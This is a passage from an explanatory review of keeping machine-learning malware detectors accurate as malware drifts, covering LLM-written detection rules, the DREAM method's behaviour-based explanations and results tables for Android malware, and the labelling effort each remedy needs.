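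The rules are also explanations. Like signatures, they don't depend on retraining, and an analyst can check them against the sandbox report. But the malware they missed had much shorter reports, often because the program had crashed or detected the sandbox, and a program that behaves differently on another machine may match different rules there. Where Gemini explains the detection in words, the detector can also change without its owner's involvement. Before the researchers had finished their experiments, Google withdrew the version of Gemini they were using.

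### Explaining by behaviour

*DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024; later version at the CCS security conference, 2025) includes behaviours in the classifier's update process so that analysts can correct them. It trains a second neural network alongside the classifier. This network compresses each app into a short list of numbers, some of which stand for named behaviours such as stealing information or controlling the phone remotely, and then rebuilds the app's features from that list. If the classifier's verdict on the rebuilt app differs from its verdict on the original, the app has probably drifted.

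An analyst who receives a drifting app corrects its family label and its list of behaviours. For an app from the GhostCtrl family, the correct list would be stealing private data, sending texts or making calls, controlling the device remotely and demanding a ransom. Both networks then train together on the corrections.

He and colleagues tested this on two collections of Android malware, with eight families each and about 5,900 apps in all. They left one family out of training, treated it as new, and gave the classifier between 10 and 100 labelled apps to learn from. The table compares F1 after ordinary retraining and after DREAM's update, for a classifier that uses Drebin's features.

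| Labelled apps | First collection, retraining | First collection, DREAM | Second collection, retraining | Second collection, DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.173 | 0.805 | 0.191 | 0.469 |
| 20 | 0.528 | 0.928 | 0.291 | 0.921 |
| 40 | 0.886 | 0.956 | 0.631 | 0.967 |
| 100 | 0.923 | 0.975 | 0.904 | 0.982 |

DREAM's improvement, averaged over both collections and three kinds of classifier, was 168% with 10 labels and 6% with 100. The 168% is so large mainly because ordinary retraining with 10 labels did little better than guessing. Other classifiers gained less. With MaMaDroid's features on the second collection, the score with 100 labels was 0.821 without DREAM and 0.839 with it.

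Wrong labels also affected DREAM less than ordinary retraining. When 3 of 50 labels were wrong, the score for ordinary retraining fell from 0.894 to 0.801, while DREAM's stayed at about 0.967. The researchers ran this test on only one collection and one set of features.

In these tests, classifiers assign malicious apps to families. For classifiers that separate malware from goodware, He and colleagues tested only whether DREAM could identify the apps that a classifier would get wrong. DREAM did this better than the method of Chen, Ding and Wagner, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.791 against 0.667. He and colleagues didn't test whether correcting behaviours helps such a classifier recover.

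DREAM explains why an app looks unfamiliar by identifying the behaviours responsible. To test these explanations, the researchers replaced those behaviours with those of a typical training app and measured what share of training apps looked less familiar than the altered app. The average share was 0.391 for DREAM, 0.351 for an adapted version of CADE and 0.144 for behaviours chosen at random. The advantage over CADE is small, and the test did not measure whether analysts find the explanations correct.

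An explanation such as "steals private data" should hold longer than "contacts domain A", because it remains true when the server moves or someone retrains the classifier. But a neural network predicts these behaviours, and He and colleagues warn that its predictions may be wrong for drifting apps. In the training data, every app in a family had the same list of behaviours, taken from published reports, so the network may have learned to predict the family and output its list. In that case, "demands a ransom" would describe the GhostCtrl family rather than the app being analysed.

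### How much labelling each remedy needs

The trials count labels in different ways. Some figures in the table are estimates from the sizes of the collections.

| Remedy | Labelled files at the start | Human work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining after an alarm (Berruz Chungata and colleagues) | 30 from each family | 30 files per retraining |
| Monthly active learning (Chen, Ding and Wagner) | 30,533 apps | 50 to 400 apps a month, with families |
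| Labelling 10% of new Android apps | 75,000 apps | About 1,400 apps a quarter |
| Labelling 10% of new Windows files | One month's files | About 6,000 files a month |
| Rejection (Barbero and colleagues) | One year's apps | About 26 rejected apps a day to inspect |
| DREAM (He and colleagues) | Several hundred to a few thousand apps, with behaviours | 10 to 100 apps per new family, with behaviours |
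| Trident (Saul and colleagues) | 11,313 files | None |

Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day. Most of the remedies need no more than that, but labelling 10% of the Windows files would take about 200 a day. Labelling 2% would take about 40 a day. Combined with the detector's own labels, that would still recover much of the lost accuracy.

Trident saves only about 66 labels a month, because the monthly retraining it replaces used labels for a random 1% of the previous month's files. In exchange, it requires running each file in a sandbox, which can take five minutes or more. Saul and colleagues expect that a company would first clear the easy files by other means.

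Labelling an app for DREAM takes more work than ordinary labelling, because the analyst has to decide which of ten behaviours the app shows as well as name its family. He et al. reduced this work by using one list of behaviours per family. Having analysts check each app separately would take longer, but the explanations would then rest on evidence from the app itself.
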